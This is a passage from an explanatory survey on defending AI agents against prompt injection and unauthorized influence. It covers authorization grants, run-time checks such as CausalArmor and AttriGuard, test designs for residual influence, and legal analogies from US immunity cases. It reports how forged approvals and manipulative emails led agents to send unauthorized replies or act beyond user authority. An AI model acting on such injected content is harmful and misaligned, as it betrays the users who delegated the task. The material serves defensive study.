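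A policy can also set permissions for each argument separately, so that an invoice can supply the payment amount but not the recipient. An inflated amount would still pass unless the policy also caps it or compares it with a purchase order. The software that carries out the action must also enforce the limit. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the system implements this policy by issuing a general credential for sending mail, the mail service will accept a message to anyone.

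An authorized source can also confirm what an untrusted one claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that ignored every outside claim would refuse the refund even if the approval was real. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, it needs the email only to know what to look for. This works only for facts that a trustworthy source has recorded, so it can't settle which laptops have the best hinges, because no official register lists them.

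Human approval can cover cases that no record settles, but it takes someone's time. To reduce the number of requests, Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related operations into one request. They also suggest stating in each request what extra access it would allow and whether a less intrusive plan exists. A person who reads only the agent's summary may still approve a mistake, because the content that misled the agent may also have shaped the summary. An approval screen for a payment should therefore show the recipient and amount from the pending call itself, with the source of each.

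### Resolving a choice or expanding a grant

Zhou and Zhang call the authority that a user delegates for a task a *grant*. Suitable outside evidence may help *resolve* a choice within the grant, but only someone with the necessary authority can *expand* the grant.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page's language should determine which of the two gets the email, but nothing on the page can authorize an email to Carol.

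The same distinction sorts the cases that could arise with the invoice:

| Situation | Resolution or expansion? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives no amount, and the invoice asks for $4,200. | Resolution | Pay $4,200. |
| The invoice asks for $6,000, and the deployer requires approval above $5,000. | Expansion | Ask for approval. |
| The user writes "pay the usual supplier", and the company's register lists account B. | Resolution, if the deployer has given the register authority over accounts | Pay account B. |
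| The user names account B, and the invoice names account C. | Expansion | Stop and ask. |
| The bank's system times out, and the agent considers paying again. | Expansion, if the first payment went through | Find out what happened to the first payment. |

The last row adapts Zhou and Zhang's example of an agent with permission to buy one item. Authority for a single purchase can run out even though the agent's credentials still work. If a request times out, it is unclear whether the agent has already used that authority.

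A user can also grant a source wide authority from the start. Qu and colleagues treat a recipe's instructions as authorized "within the delegated scope" when a user asks an agent to follow the recipe. The recipe may then determine the ingredients and quantities in a grocery order, but not the delivery address. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent could accept instructions from a manager's task list, but only for a set of actions fixed in advance.

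Without such bounds, the distinction gives little protection. He et al., like CaMeL's developers, therefore exclude some requests from their system's scope, such as a request to complete every task in a file that strangers can edit.

### Checking an action before it runs

Some systems let the agent read everything and check each proposed action just before it takes effect.

CausalArmor measures how much an action depends on each source. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply it only to actions with serious consequences, such as sending a message or changing a file. For each part X of the context, the system calculates

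influence of X = log P(action | whole context) − log P(action | context without X)

where P is the probability that a model assigns to the action. In an example with invented numbers, the probability of a transfer to account C is 0.6 with the whole context, 0.5 without the user's request and 0.01 without the invoice. With natural logarithms, the request's influence is 0.18 and the invoice's is 4.09. The transfer depends mainly on the invoice, so CausalArmor flags the invoice. The full method divides both figures by the length of the action, and designers can adjust how far an outside source must approach or exceed the user's influence before the system flags it.

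A language model then removes instructions from the flagged text, the system deletes the reasoning the agent produced after reading that text, and the agent chooses again. Many commercial providers don't supply the probabilities needed for the calculation, so a smaller model estimates them.

AttriGuard uses a second run instead of probabilities. At each step, a language model rewrites the outside text so that it has less power to direct the agent. For example, it turns structured data into prose and changes "you should send the report" to a statement that the text recommends sending it. The agent then chooses its next action again, with the same history but the rewritten text. If the second run produces the same tool call, the original call goes ahead. If it produces a call to the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.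 Otherwise the system blocks the original call. The agent works from the original text except during this check, because rewriting can lose details. In He and colleagues' tests, one agent completed 62% of ordinary tasks when it worked only from rewritten text, compared with 71% under the normal design.

*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AttnLocate, a system that uses attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model writes a tool call. A small neural network learns to recognize the pattern that appears when a passage has guided the call, and marks where the passage begins and ends. The system then looks up who supplied the passage and whether that supplier has enough authority for the action. A deployer can change these authority levels without retraining the network. But each supplier has only one level, so a deployer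 can't use the levels to let an invoice determine the amount of a payment but not the recipient.

PROVISO, Yan and colleagues' system, compares the proposed action with an alternative, which may be a refusal or a different way to continue the task. A small network takes as input the trusted information, the outside information and both candidates, each labelled with its role. It is trained on past outcomes to estimate which candidate is more likely to be both safe and useful. In the invoice case, the system would ideally choose paying account B over paying account C, instead of blocking the payment.

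The table gives one set of results for each system. The tests differ too much to rank them.

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro as a shop assistant | 3.7% (88.9% without it) | 71.0% (73.6% without it) | 1.38 times the running time |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo | 0% of standard attacks; 6 of 61 tailored ones | 54% (60% without it) | About three times the running time and twice the tokens |
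| AttnLocate, ten model configurations | Missed 6.6% of unauthorized actions and wrongly flagged 6.7% of others | Not measured | Access to the model's internals and labelled training examples |
| PROVISO, Gemma 4 31B on AgentDojo | 7 of 2,516 | 85 of 97 | Two complete runs of each task and labelled outcomes for each setting |

The program that generated the tailored attacks on AttriGuard had information about how the defence worked and 200 attempts at each case. Other defences attacked in the same way failed in between 25% and 82% of cases. Every successful attack on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a particular website, which could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task. AttriGuard was also much faster than CaMeL, which took about seven times as long as an undefended agent in the same comparison.

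AttnLocate found 97% of unauthorized actions when the input was at most 256 tokens long, but 86% when it exceeded 2,048. Real agents often read far more than that. The method adds no calls to another language model, but it can't protect an agent whose provider keeps the attention weights private.

PROVISO chose between two complete runs, each protected by a different existing defence. Used alone, those defences let through 5 and 8 attacks and completed 81% of tasks under attack, while PROVISO let through 7 and completed 85%. Choosing between the runs therefore helped the agent finish more tasks but did not make it noticeably safer. This test also doesn't show whether tracking provenance helps, because the outside text entered as part of each candidate run without its own label. In a separate test on detecting malicious add-ons for agents, removing the role labels made almost no difference.

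A simulated payment task is closer to the invoice example. The user authorized an invoice, and in a quarter of the cases the files the agent read contradicted it. PROVISO produced a fully correct payment in 88% of cases and an unsafe one in fewer than 0.4%. Yan and colleagues did not test attacks designed against PROVISO itself. Because the network learns its decisions from examples, there is also no guarantee that it will follow the rule about recipients.

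### When permitted influence looks like an attack

A payment's amount should depend on the invoice, so a check that measures only dependence may flag a correct payment. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 24 matched cases. In one case, the user asks for a transfer to Alice. The user also supplies her account number in one version, while in the other the agent gets the same number from a legitimate banking tool. The transfer is identical and equally authorized in both versions.

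The researchers reconstructed CausalArmor's score from its published description, because the code was not available, and calculated it with two models. Moving the account number to the tool made the transfer look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 points with one and 1.01 with the other. When the agent instead proposed an unauthorized action, such as a transfer to a different person, the score differed from the authorized version's by only 0.53 and 0.46 points. A threshold that cleared every authorized action missed 75% of the unauthorized ones with one model and 62.5% with the other.

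The score measured influence correctly, but the rule is about authority. This mistake does less harm in CausalArmor than in a system that only blocks flagged actions, because CausalArmor cleans the text and lets the agent try again. That may be why Kim and colleagues found so little loss on ordinary tasks.

In 240 trials of each kind based on the matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47% of authorized actions and 36% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its final judge was stricter with unauthorized actions, but fewer of them reached it because the second run more often proposed exactly the same call, which then passed automatically.

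AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish 14 tasks while reading text that conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defence and 2 of 70 with it. The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, but in none of the 9 where it wrongly blocked an authorized one. Asking the user to confirm a flagged action instead of blocking it, as He and colleagues suggest, would help when the action is authorized.

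A third system, AgentWatcher, uses a language model to reason about the text that influenced an action. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions, authorized or not. For example, an invoice that names account C conflicts with the user's request to pay account B, even if the agent correctly proposes to pay B. Stopping the payment is reasonable if the system then asks the user what to do, but not if it silently drops the payment.

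These results suggest using an influence check to find which source determined each part of an action, then looking in the authorization table to see whether that source was allowed to determine it. For the invoice, the amount and the recipient would need separate checks, because a single score for the whole transfer mixes permitted and forbidden influence.

### Whether the problem is permanent

All these safeguards depend on the agent, or something checking it, being able to tell which actions are legitimate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that outside content can manipulate this judgment too. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms of sharing. They apply the same test to an agent's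 actions.

An agent can be wrong about the facts, such as whether the head of department approved a refund, or about what the facts justify. Suppose an email asks it to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting for days and may leave. Confirming may well serve the user if the story is true, but if someone invented it, the email makes the agent act against the user's interests.

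Their proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. Acting is right in one and wrong in the other. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, p, in both. It wrongly holds back in the legitimate case with probability 1 − p and wrongly acts in the other with probability p, and

(1 − p) + p = 1

Whatever the agent's policy, reducing one kind of error increases the other by the same amount. Better reasoning doesn't help, because nothing the agent has observed distinguishes the two situations.

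They also tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for information. With ordinary test emails, it sent an unauthorized reply in fewer than 1% of cases. When another model repeatedly revised the emails, the assistant sent an unauthorized reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, typically after accepting a false claim that the user had given permission. There is weaker evidence that agents misjudge what true facts justify. Appeals to the user's interests rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They appeared to work 79% of the time on GPT-5.2, but many of the successful emails also contained false claims about permission, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't consider that figure reliable. All these models have since been succeeded by newer ones, but the proof does not depend on the model.

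The best reply begins with the proof's assumption that there are two situations the agent can't tell apart. Whether such situations exist depends on what the agent can verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest checking claims against outside records, using cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, and consulting the user, each of which can give the agent information that distinguishes the legitimate case from the other one.

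A rule about authority can also spare the agent from having to tell the two situations apart. Whether the notice about account C is honest or forged, the agent should stop and ask, because an invoice can't authorize a change of account. If the notice is honest, the payment may be late, which is the drawback the proof predicts, but a late payment usually costs much less than sending money to a thief.

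Clear rules from the user also reduce unauthorized actions. In 100 email threads with no attacker, a colleague asked the agent to do one thing the user had authorized and another that required writing to an outsider without the user's approval. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that outside messages needed their approval, the figures fell to 12%, 0% and 0%.

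Experience of what a user normally permits was a less dependable guide. In another experiment, agents received a request outside their authority, either immediately or after up to ten ordinary requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 30% of the improper requests without that history and 7% with it, while GPT-5.4 carried out 36% without it and 25% with it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that someone who can influence the early exchanges might distort the agent's idea of what is normal.

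The reply is weakest when the agent's task is to form an opinion. The agent can't look up which submitted paper deserves acceptance, and asking the user would defeat the purpose of delegating the work. A designer can still limit the harm from a wrong opinion. The shopping agent can have a budget and buy only from shops that accept returns, and a journal can treat the agent's score as one opinion among several and leave the decision to an editor.

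## Testing whether unauthorized information changes an agent's actions

Most tests of agents check only whether the agent completed its task. An agent that pays the right amount to the right account passes, even if it took the account number from a stranger's note that happened to match the user's request. If a later request omits the account number and a stranger's note gives the wrong one, that agent may pay the wrong account.

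### Successes that hide a violation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined successes on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They had GPT-5 check each transcript for faults such as breaking the company's rules, inventing a policy or claiming to have done something the agent never did. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained at least one such fault. Many of these faults have nothing to do with unauthorized information, and the three models tested are no longer current, but the study shows that a success rate can leave many faults undetected.

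A success rate also doesn't measure influence that has not yet changed an action. Run-time checks such as CausalArmor test for this influence one action at a time. A test before deployment can cover hundreds of cases and vary what the agent reads in ways that a live system can't.

### Changing only the source

Liao and colleagues built their audit from 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next action. They wrote 250 themselves and adapted the rest from two existing benchmarks. Each task supplies eight pieces of information, such as the user's current request, a trusted lookup, an old memory or an outsider's note. Each also has three decision targets, namely the tool and two of its arguments, which makes 1,350 targets in all. The researchers labelled every piece of information separately for every target:

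- *valid* if its source has authority over the target and it supports the correct answer;
- *invalid* if its source lacks authority and it offers a different answer;
- *neutral* in other cases, including an unauthorized source that agrees with the correct answer.

The main experiment starts from a context with no invalid information and adds one statement. Suppose a customer wants to exchange some items, and the added statement tells the agent to cancel the order instead. The two versions of this context differ only in a tag, which marks the statement as trusted and current in one and as untrusted and external in the other. A second pair adds a statement that supports the exchange. In every version, the model receives a written policy specifying which sources have authority.

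Across five open-weight models, changing the tag changed the audited part of the action in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct answer, and in 1.7% when the statement supported that answer. Most of the changes in the competing cases were improvements. When the tag went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of targets went from wrong to correct and 1.2% from correct to wrong. The models evidently gave the statement less weight when its source was tagged as untrusted, as they should.

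A sensitive model is thus not necessarily bad, and the error rates are more informative than the number of changes. The last column below, calculated from the error rates, gives the share of a trusted statement's effect that remained when the same statement was tagged as untrusted.

| Model | Errors with no added statement | With a trusted competing statement | With the same statement untrusted | Share of effect remaining |
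|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% | No clear effect to measure |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 93% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% | 68% |
| All five | 6.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 51% |

An "error" here is any departure from the original correct answer. A model that follows a trusted statement that contradicts this answer may be behaving reasonably, so the third column shows how much influence the statement has when it is allowed to influence the model. On average, the untrusted tag removed about half of that influence. Llama changed its actions in 8.3% of cases when the tag changed, compared with 1.2% for Qwen3-30B, and was much better at discounting the untrusted statement.

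### When the good evidence is missing

In the experiment above, the correct answer always had full support. To test what happens when that support is incomplete, Liao and colleagues compared three contexts. The *full* context contains everything, the *mixed* context leaves out one valid piece of information, and the *clean* context leaves out that same piece and all the invalid information. Unlike the clean condition in other experiments, this one also lacks some authorized evidence.

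In one task, an agent has to book baggage. The user has just authorized two bags, but an old stored preference says four.

| Context | Current authorization: two bags | Old preference: four bags | Qwen3-4B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Present | Present | 2 |
| Mixed | Removed | Present | 4 |
| Clean | Removed | Removed | 2 |

A test that used only the full context would record a success, but the mixed context shows that the old preference could still determine the agent's actions.

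In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 3.0%), the answer was correct in the full and clean contexts but wrong in the mixed one. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 4.1% across the four models in this experiment.

For Qwen3-4B under the simplest prompt, the pattern occurred in 2.2% of comparisons, but the overall error rates were almost identical, at 27.4% in the mixed context and 27.3% in the clean one. Removing the invalid information must therefore have made correct answers wrong about as often as it made wrong answers correct, so the 2.2% is not a net effect. When a model lacks the evidence it needs, its answers are partly guesses, and almost any change to the prompt can change a guess. A better test would also remove the same number of neutral pieces of information, to measure how many answers change for reasons unrelated to authority.

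Without the authorization, many of these contexts no longer determine an answer. In the baggage task, for example, the best response may be to ask the user how many bags to book, but the audit required a value.

The problem was larger in a related experiment, where two models relied on an unauthorized note almost as much as on a trusted source. When the researchers removed one valid piece of information, along with anything that competed with the correct answer, the models got 58.7% of targets wrong. Restoring the missing piece from its trusted source reduced errors to 6.1%. Supplying the same words as an unauthorized external note reduced them to 7.7%, and the two versions produced the same output 97% of the time. Explicitly telling the models not to use such notes, even when they support a plausible answer, made little difference. The note had 97.3% of the trusted source's effect on the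 audit's measure of how strongly a model favours an answer, and 94.5% when the models were told not to use it.

These models partly discounted an unauthorized statement that contradicted better evidence, but readily accepted one that supplied missing information. An agent told to "pay the usual supplier" might likewise take the account number from the invoice if the company's register is unavailable. If that number happens to be right, the payment passes an ordinary test.

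### What the written policy changed

Liao and colleagues removed the policy on which sources have authority and repeated the experiment with competing statements. Errors caused by untrusted statements rose from 9.5% to 14.9%. The effect varied widely between models. Mistral's errors rose from 2.7% to 20.8%, while DeepSeek did slightly better without the policy, though that difference could be due to chance.

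Much of the improvement seems to have come from the policy making the models more resistant to contradiction in general, rather than better at telling sources apart. Errors also fell when the competing statement was marked as trusted, from 15.9% to 12.2%, and only about 1.7 points of the 5.4-point gain depended on the tag. If the test had used only untrusted statements, the whole gain would have looked like respect for authority.

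### How far the results reach

The audit depends on people deciding which information is valid, and they often disagreed. Three outside annotators independently relabelled 300 targets using the same written guide. All three chose the same label for 67% of the 2,400 pairings of a target with a piece of information. Agreement was 85% on the simpler question of whether a piece of information was invalid. After correction for chance, both figures are about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' consensus matched the researchers' own labels 79% of the time.

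The researchers used their own labels to build the mixed and clean contexts, so different labellers would have removed different information. The confidence interval around 2.4% doesn't include this uncertainty. The comparison between trusted and untrusted tags depends less on the labellers' judgment, because the tag states whether the source has authority.

If two careful labellers can't agree on whether last year's note may settle the payment date, the authorization table is unclear, and a deployed agent can't be expected to apply it. The tester should resolve such cases before running any tests, and report results separately for the targets on which the labellers agreed from the start.

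The tags are another weak point because they are only text. Real provenance comes from the channel through which information arrives, but models may treat information as having come through a particular channel because of a claim in the text. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a user's report of a tool's answer swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's own result. Models also differ in how they respond to a description of a source. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), raising a source's stated reliability from 20% to 90% increased a Gemma model's susceptibility to the source's wrong answers from 1.3% to 58.6%, while a Qwen model's stayed between 26% and 28%. A realistic test should deliver the barred information through the actual mailbox or web page, and include some documents whose text falsely labels them as trusted.

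The audit's main models were open-weight, partly because its scoring method requires probabilities that many commercial providers withhold. The researchers deliberately put competing information into every task, so the rates they measured don't predict how often a deployed agent will fail.

### Commercial models and irrelevant memories

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence on commercial models in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave agents professional tasks along with memories of the user's private life. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. They counted how many important settings the agent changed to a worse value than it chose without memories.

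In all eight models, memories that suggested a bias such as impatience or thrift worsened 38% to 83% of these settings. Neutral memories of similar length and detail worsened 5% to 12%. Neutral memories are a better baseline than an empty memory because they separate the effect of the memories' content from the effect of having any memories at all.

For GPT-5.4, the rate was 7% with neutral memories, 50% with biased ones, and 33% with biased ones when the prompt also told the model to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones. Residual influence was therefore (33 − 7) ÷ (50 − 7), or about 60%, assuming the instruction would not have changed the 7% rate with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible in an earlier model, so the rates are a worst case.

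### A test protocol

The same design can test the agent that pays invoices. Suppose its deployer lets it pay on any day up to the due date, and the barred information is the confidential message about the supplier's insolvency. The tester counts how often the agent waits until the last day.

| Condition | Insolvency message | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Replaced by a harmless message of similar length | None |
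| Exposed | Present | None |
| Instructed | Present | An order not to use confidential messages |
| Instructed control | Replaced by the harmless message | The same order |
| Separated | In the mailbox, but software withholds it from the deciding model | Separation |
| Separated control | Replaced by the harmless message | The same separation |

Many juror studies lacked the exposed condition. The two controls are needed because a safeguard can change behaviour by itself, as the warning to graders did. If a safeguard's control differs from the clean condition, the tester should measure the effect that remains under that safeguard by comparing it with that control rather than with the clean condition.

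The test then takes five steps:

1. Write the authorization rule, choose the decision target and have two people label the information independently.
2. Set the largest residual influence that would be acceptable, before seeing any results.
3. Write many different scenarios, varying the supplier, the amount and the wording, and run each one in every condition.
4. Record each target separately, and count stopping to ask the user as an outcome of its own.
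5. Check that exposure had an effect, and only then calculate what share of it remains.

Medical researchers use an equivalent design when they compare a new drug with both an established drug and a placebo. Tang, Yu and Tang (2014, *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*) likewise require evidence that the established drug beats the placebo before testing what fraction of its benefit the new drug keeps. Without that evidence, a trial can't distinguish a good drug from one that does nothing. In the agent test, if exposure has no effect, the tester can try again with a stronger message or a less clear-cut scenario.

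The protocol also suits agents trained to resist manipulative information uptake, with training as the safeguard.

### A confidence interval for residual influence

Suppose the tester writes 1,000 scenarios and runs each once per condition. The agent waits until the last day in 40% of clean runs, 60% of exposed runs and 54% of instructed runs. These are the invented rates used earlier to introduce residual influence, which was 70% with the instruction. The agent waits in 41% of separated runs, so residual influence with separation is 5%. In both controls, it waits in 40% of runs.

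Each of these is a ratio of two uncertain differences, so the usual margin of error for a percentage doesn't apply. One solution is to test every possible value of residual influence and keep those that fit the data. Let *s*, *e* and *c* be the safeguarded, exposed and clean rates, written as fractions. For a candidate value θ, calculate

D = s − θe − (1 − θ)c

If θ is the true residual influence, D should differ from zero only by chance. With *n* independent runs in each condition, its standard error, which measures the typical size of that chance difference, is

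SE = √{[s(1 − s) + θ²e(1 − e) + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)] ÷ n}

The 95% confidence interval contains every θ for which D is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. For the instruction, a θ of 100% would mean that it did nothing. This θ gives D = 0.54 − 0.60 = −0.06, which is outside the limit of ±0.043, so the data rule it out. A θ of 80% gives D = −0.02, which is within its limit of ±0.040, so 80% is in the interval.

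The full interval runs from 51% to 91% for the instruction and from −19% to 24% for separation. If the tester had decided in advance to accept any safeguard shown to leave less than a quarter of the effect, separation would pass narrowly and the instruction would fail. With only 100 runs per condition and the same rates, the instruction's interval would run from 2% to 172%, which is too wide to be of much use.

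The number of runs needed rises steeply as the standard becomes stricter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for calculating this number for language-model tests. It multiplies the variance by a constant and divides by the square of the difference to be detected. For a 95% interval and an 80% chance of success, the constant is 7.85. Suppose a safeguard removes the whole effect, and the tester wants to show that less than a quarter remains. At θ = 0.25, the variance term in the square brackets is 0.39, and a quarter of the 20-point effect is 0.05. The tester needs 7.85 × 0.39 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,220 runs in each condition.

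| What the test must show | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| Less than half of the effect remains | about 280 |
| Less than a quarter remains | about 1,220 |
| Less than a tenth remains | about 8,600 |

If exposure moved the rate by 10 points instead of 20, each number would be about four times as large. Drug trials have a similar problem. In *Sample size estimation for the averted events ratio*, Dunn, Stirrup and Glidden (2025) calculate that a trial needs about two and a half times as many participants to show that a new treatment preserves 80% of an older one's effect as to show that it preserves 70%.

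These calculations treat every run as independent, which would be wrong if the tester wrote 100 scenarios and ran each ten times, because runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other. Miller found that on one reading test, in which many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were unrelated. Repeating a scenario reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but after a few repetitions it is more useful to add new scenarios, because repetition can't show whether the result holds for other suppliers and messages.

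Running the same scenarios in every condition usually helps, because subtracting one condition from another within each scenario largely cancels out differences in difficulty. The simplest way to get an interval from such data is the bootstrap, which draws scenarios at random from the set, with replacement, recalculates residual influence, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Whenever a scenario is drawn, all of its runs must be included. If exposure had only a weak effect, the denominator will be close to zero in some repetitions, and the method based on D is safer. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles related runs and corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters when a tester checks several safeguards on several targets.

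### Checking that authorized information still counts

An agent that always pays an invoice on the day it arrives would pass this test. The insolvency message can't delay its payments, so the message's residual influence is zero when the agent is compared with its own control. But the agent would also ignore every legitimate reason to pay on another day.

To catch this, the tester changes a piece of authorized information and checks that the action changes accordingly. In the payment date example, half of the invoices could offer a discount for early payment. These runs contain no insolvency message, and the numbers are again invented.

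| Safeguard | Last-day payments without a discount | With a discount | Share of the discount's normal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 12% | 100% |
| Instruction | 40% | 15% | 89% |
| Separation | 40% | 38% | 7% |

Separation did best at blocking the insolvency message, but it fails this test. A likely cause is that the software passes on only the sum and the due date, so the deciding model receives no information about the discount. The designer could add the payment terms to the permitted fields and then run both tests again, since the new field might also let barred information through.

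Dabas and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a small language model removed irrelevant memories before the agent read them. It removed every biased memory in their main test, where private life and work were cleanly separated. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and still let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. In one of these cases, the task was planning meals, and the relevant memory was that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which implies a vegetarian diet.

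Even without a filter, models give some information too much influence and other information too little. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give each remembered fact the right amount of influence, which could be none, a limited supporting role or control over a main conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol did best overall, but it gave at least one fact too much influence in 53% of its answers and at least one too little in 36%. It got every fact right in 28%. Of the other models, only Qwen3-8B underused facts more often than it overused them. Training models with two common methods reduced one kind of error but increased the other. A single score for resisting barred information would have counted some of that training as an improvement, because it would not have measured the increase in underuse.

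## Showing afterwards that a decision did not rest on barred information

Suppose the agent pays the invoice on the last permitted day, and an investigator later finds that the confidential message about the supplier's insolvency was in its context. A test before deployment can estimate how such messages affect payments in general, but the investigator has to judge one past payment. American criminal courts face a similar problem when prosecutors charge someone the government has already forced to testify.

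### Who has to prove it

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves in a criminal case. A federal law lets the government compel testimony anyway if neither the testimony nor anything derived from it will be used against the witness. In the Supreme Court case *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses who had refused to testify under this law argued that nobody could enforce that condition. They said a prosecutor might pick up names or leads from the testimony, and cross-examination would not reveal every subtle advantage.

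The Court upheld the law because it put the burden of proof on the prosecution. Once a defendant shows that they testified under immunity, the prosecution must prove that all its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". Rebutting particular signs of contamination is not enough, and the defendant doesn't have to rely on the prosecutors' good faith.

Most courts require the prosecution to show only that its evidence is more likely than not independent of the barred information. The burden is still heavy, because the prosecution must show this for every piece of evidence, and the court must exclude any piece that doesn't meet the standard.

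There is a good case for giving the same burden to a company that runs an agent, because the company holds the logs and controls the model, while the supplier sees only a late payment. *Kastigar* doesn't apply to such disputes, so the company would have to accept the burden in a contract or its own policy. If it then kept no records, it could not show that the message hadn't influenced the payment, even if the agent had ignored the message.

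### Witnesses who had heard the testimony

In July 1987 Oliver North, a former staff member of the White House's National Security Council, testified to Congress under immunity for six days about secret arms sales to Iran. Television carried the testimony live. The prosecutors sealed evidence before it began, took precautions to avoid it, and kept a file of their accidental exposures to it. A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989.

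Many of the witnesses against North had followed the broadcasts, some closely. The trial judge saw no problem, because the prosecutors had identified the important witnesses before North testified, and because he thought it didn't matter if the broadcasts had refreshed a witness's memory as long as the witness told the truth.

In *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both reasons by two votes to one and set aside the convictions. The court imagined a witness who has forgotten an event, then remembers it after sitting in the public gallery and hearing the defendant's compelled testimony. Even if the prosecutors found this witness independently and the recovered memory is accurate, the witness's evidence still depends on the compelled testimony.

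The judge had also relied on warnings to witnesses not to repeat anything they had learned from North. The D.C. Circuit doubted that witnesses could filter every answer. Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal a failure unless a witness mentioned where a fact came from. The court therefore ordered a hearing to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. The prosecution could show that a witness had never been exposed, or that prosecutors had recorded everything in the testimony before the exposure.

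In a second opinion that year, the D.C. Circuit explained that the prosecution could rely on proof other than an earlier recording. But if witnesses could not tell how much the exposure had affected them, their uncertainty would count against the prosecution. In *US v. Poindexter* (1991), the same court reversed all five convictions of North's former superior because the prosecution had not met its burden.

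Courts disagree about whether compelled testimony may influence a prosecutor's planning. One appeals court forbade this after a prosecutor had read three volumes of a defendant's testimony, reasoning that he could not have forgotten it. Others tolerate a slight influence on strategy, because otherwise immunity from use of the testimony could become immunity from prosecution whenever a prosecutor saw it. The same question arises if a barred message affects which files an agent opens, even though every detail of the final payment comes from an authorized source. Under the authorization table, the insolvency message may not prompt even a question to the user.

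### A witness who denied any influence

In *United States v. Allen* (2017), the Second Circuit, an appeals court in New York, considered how much weight to give a witness's denial that barred information had influenced his testimony. British regulators had compelled two bankers, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to answer questions about the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Their colleague Paul Robson read the transcripts closely and took notes, then became a witness for the American prosecutors.

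Robson testified that the transcripts had not influenced his evidence in any way. He also agreed that his testimony at trial was very different from what he had told the regulators before reading the transcripts. He said he had learned no new facts from them, but later admitted that they described conversations he had not known about.

The Second Circuit held that when a witness's account becomes significantly more incriminating after exposure to barred information, the witness's general denial that the exposure affected it is not enough. The trial judge had also relied on other evidence that supported the testimony of the witness, Robson, but this evidence did not show where his testimony came from. The court wrote that the most effective proof is a matching account from before the exposure.

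### Where it came from and whether it mattered

The independent-source rule lets courts admit evidence that investigators first found illegally if they later obtain it lawfully and without relying on the illegal discovery. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse and saw suspicious bales. They left, obtained a warrant without mentioning what they had seen, and returned about eight hours after the first entry to seize 270 bales of marijuana.

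The U.S. Supreme Court held that the bales could be evidence if the second search was genuinely independent of the first. Leaving the first entry out of the warrant application was not enough, because the sight of the bales might have prompted the agents to apply. The trial judge had not decided whether they would have applied anyway, so the Court sent the case back. It added that the agents' assurances would not settle the matter if the facts made them implausible. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, would have required a verifiable fact, such as an application begun before the illegal entry.

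In harmless-error review, an appeal court assumes that the jury heard something it should not have, and upholds the conviction only if it is convinced beyond a reasonable doubt that the jury would have reached the same verdict without it. In *Allen*, the prosecutors pointed to their many documents. But they had possessed those documents before Robson cooperated and had not charged the two men, which suggested that his evidence made a difference. The court reversed the convictions and dismissed the charges.

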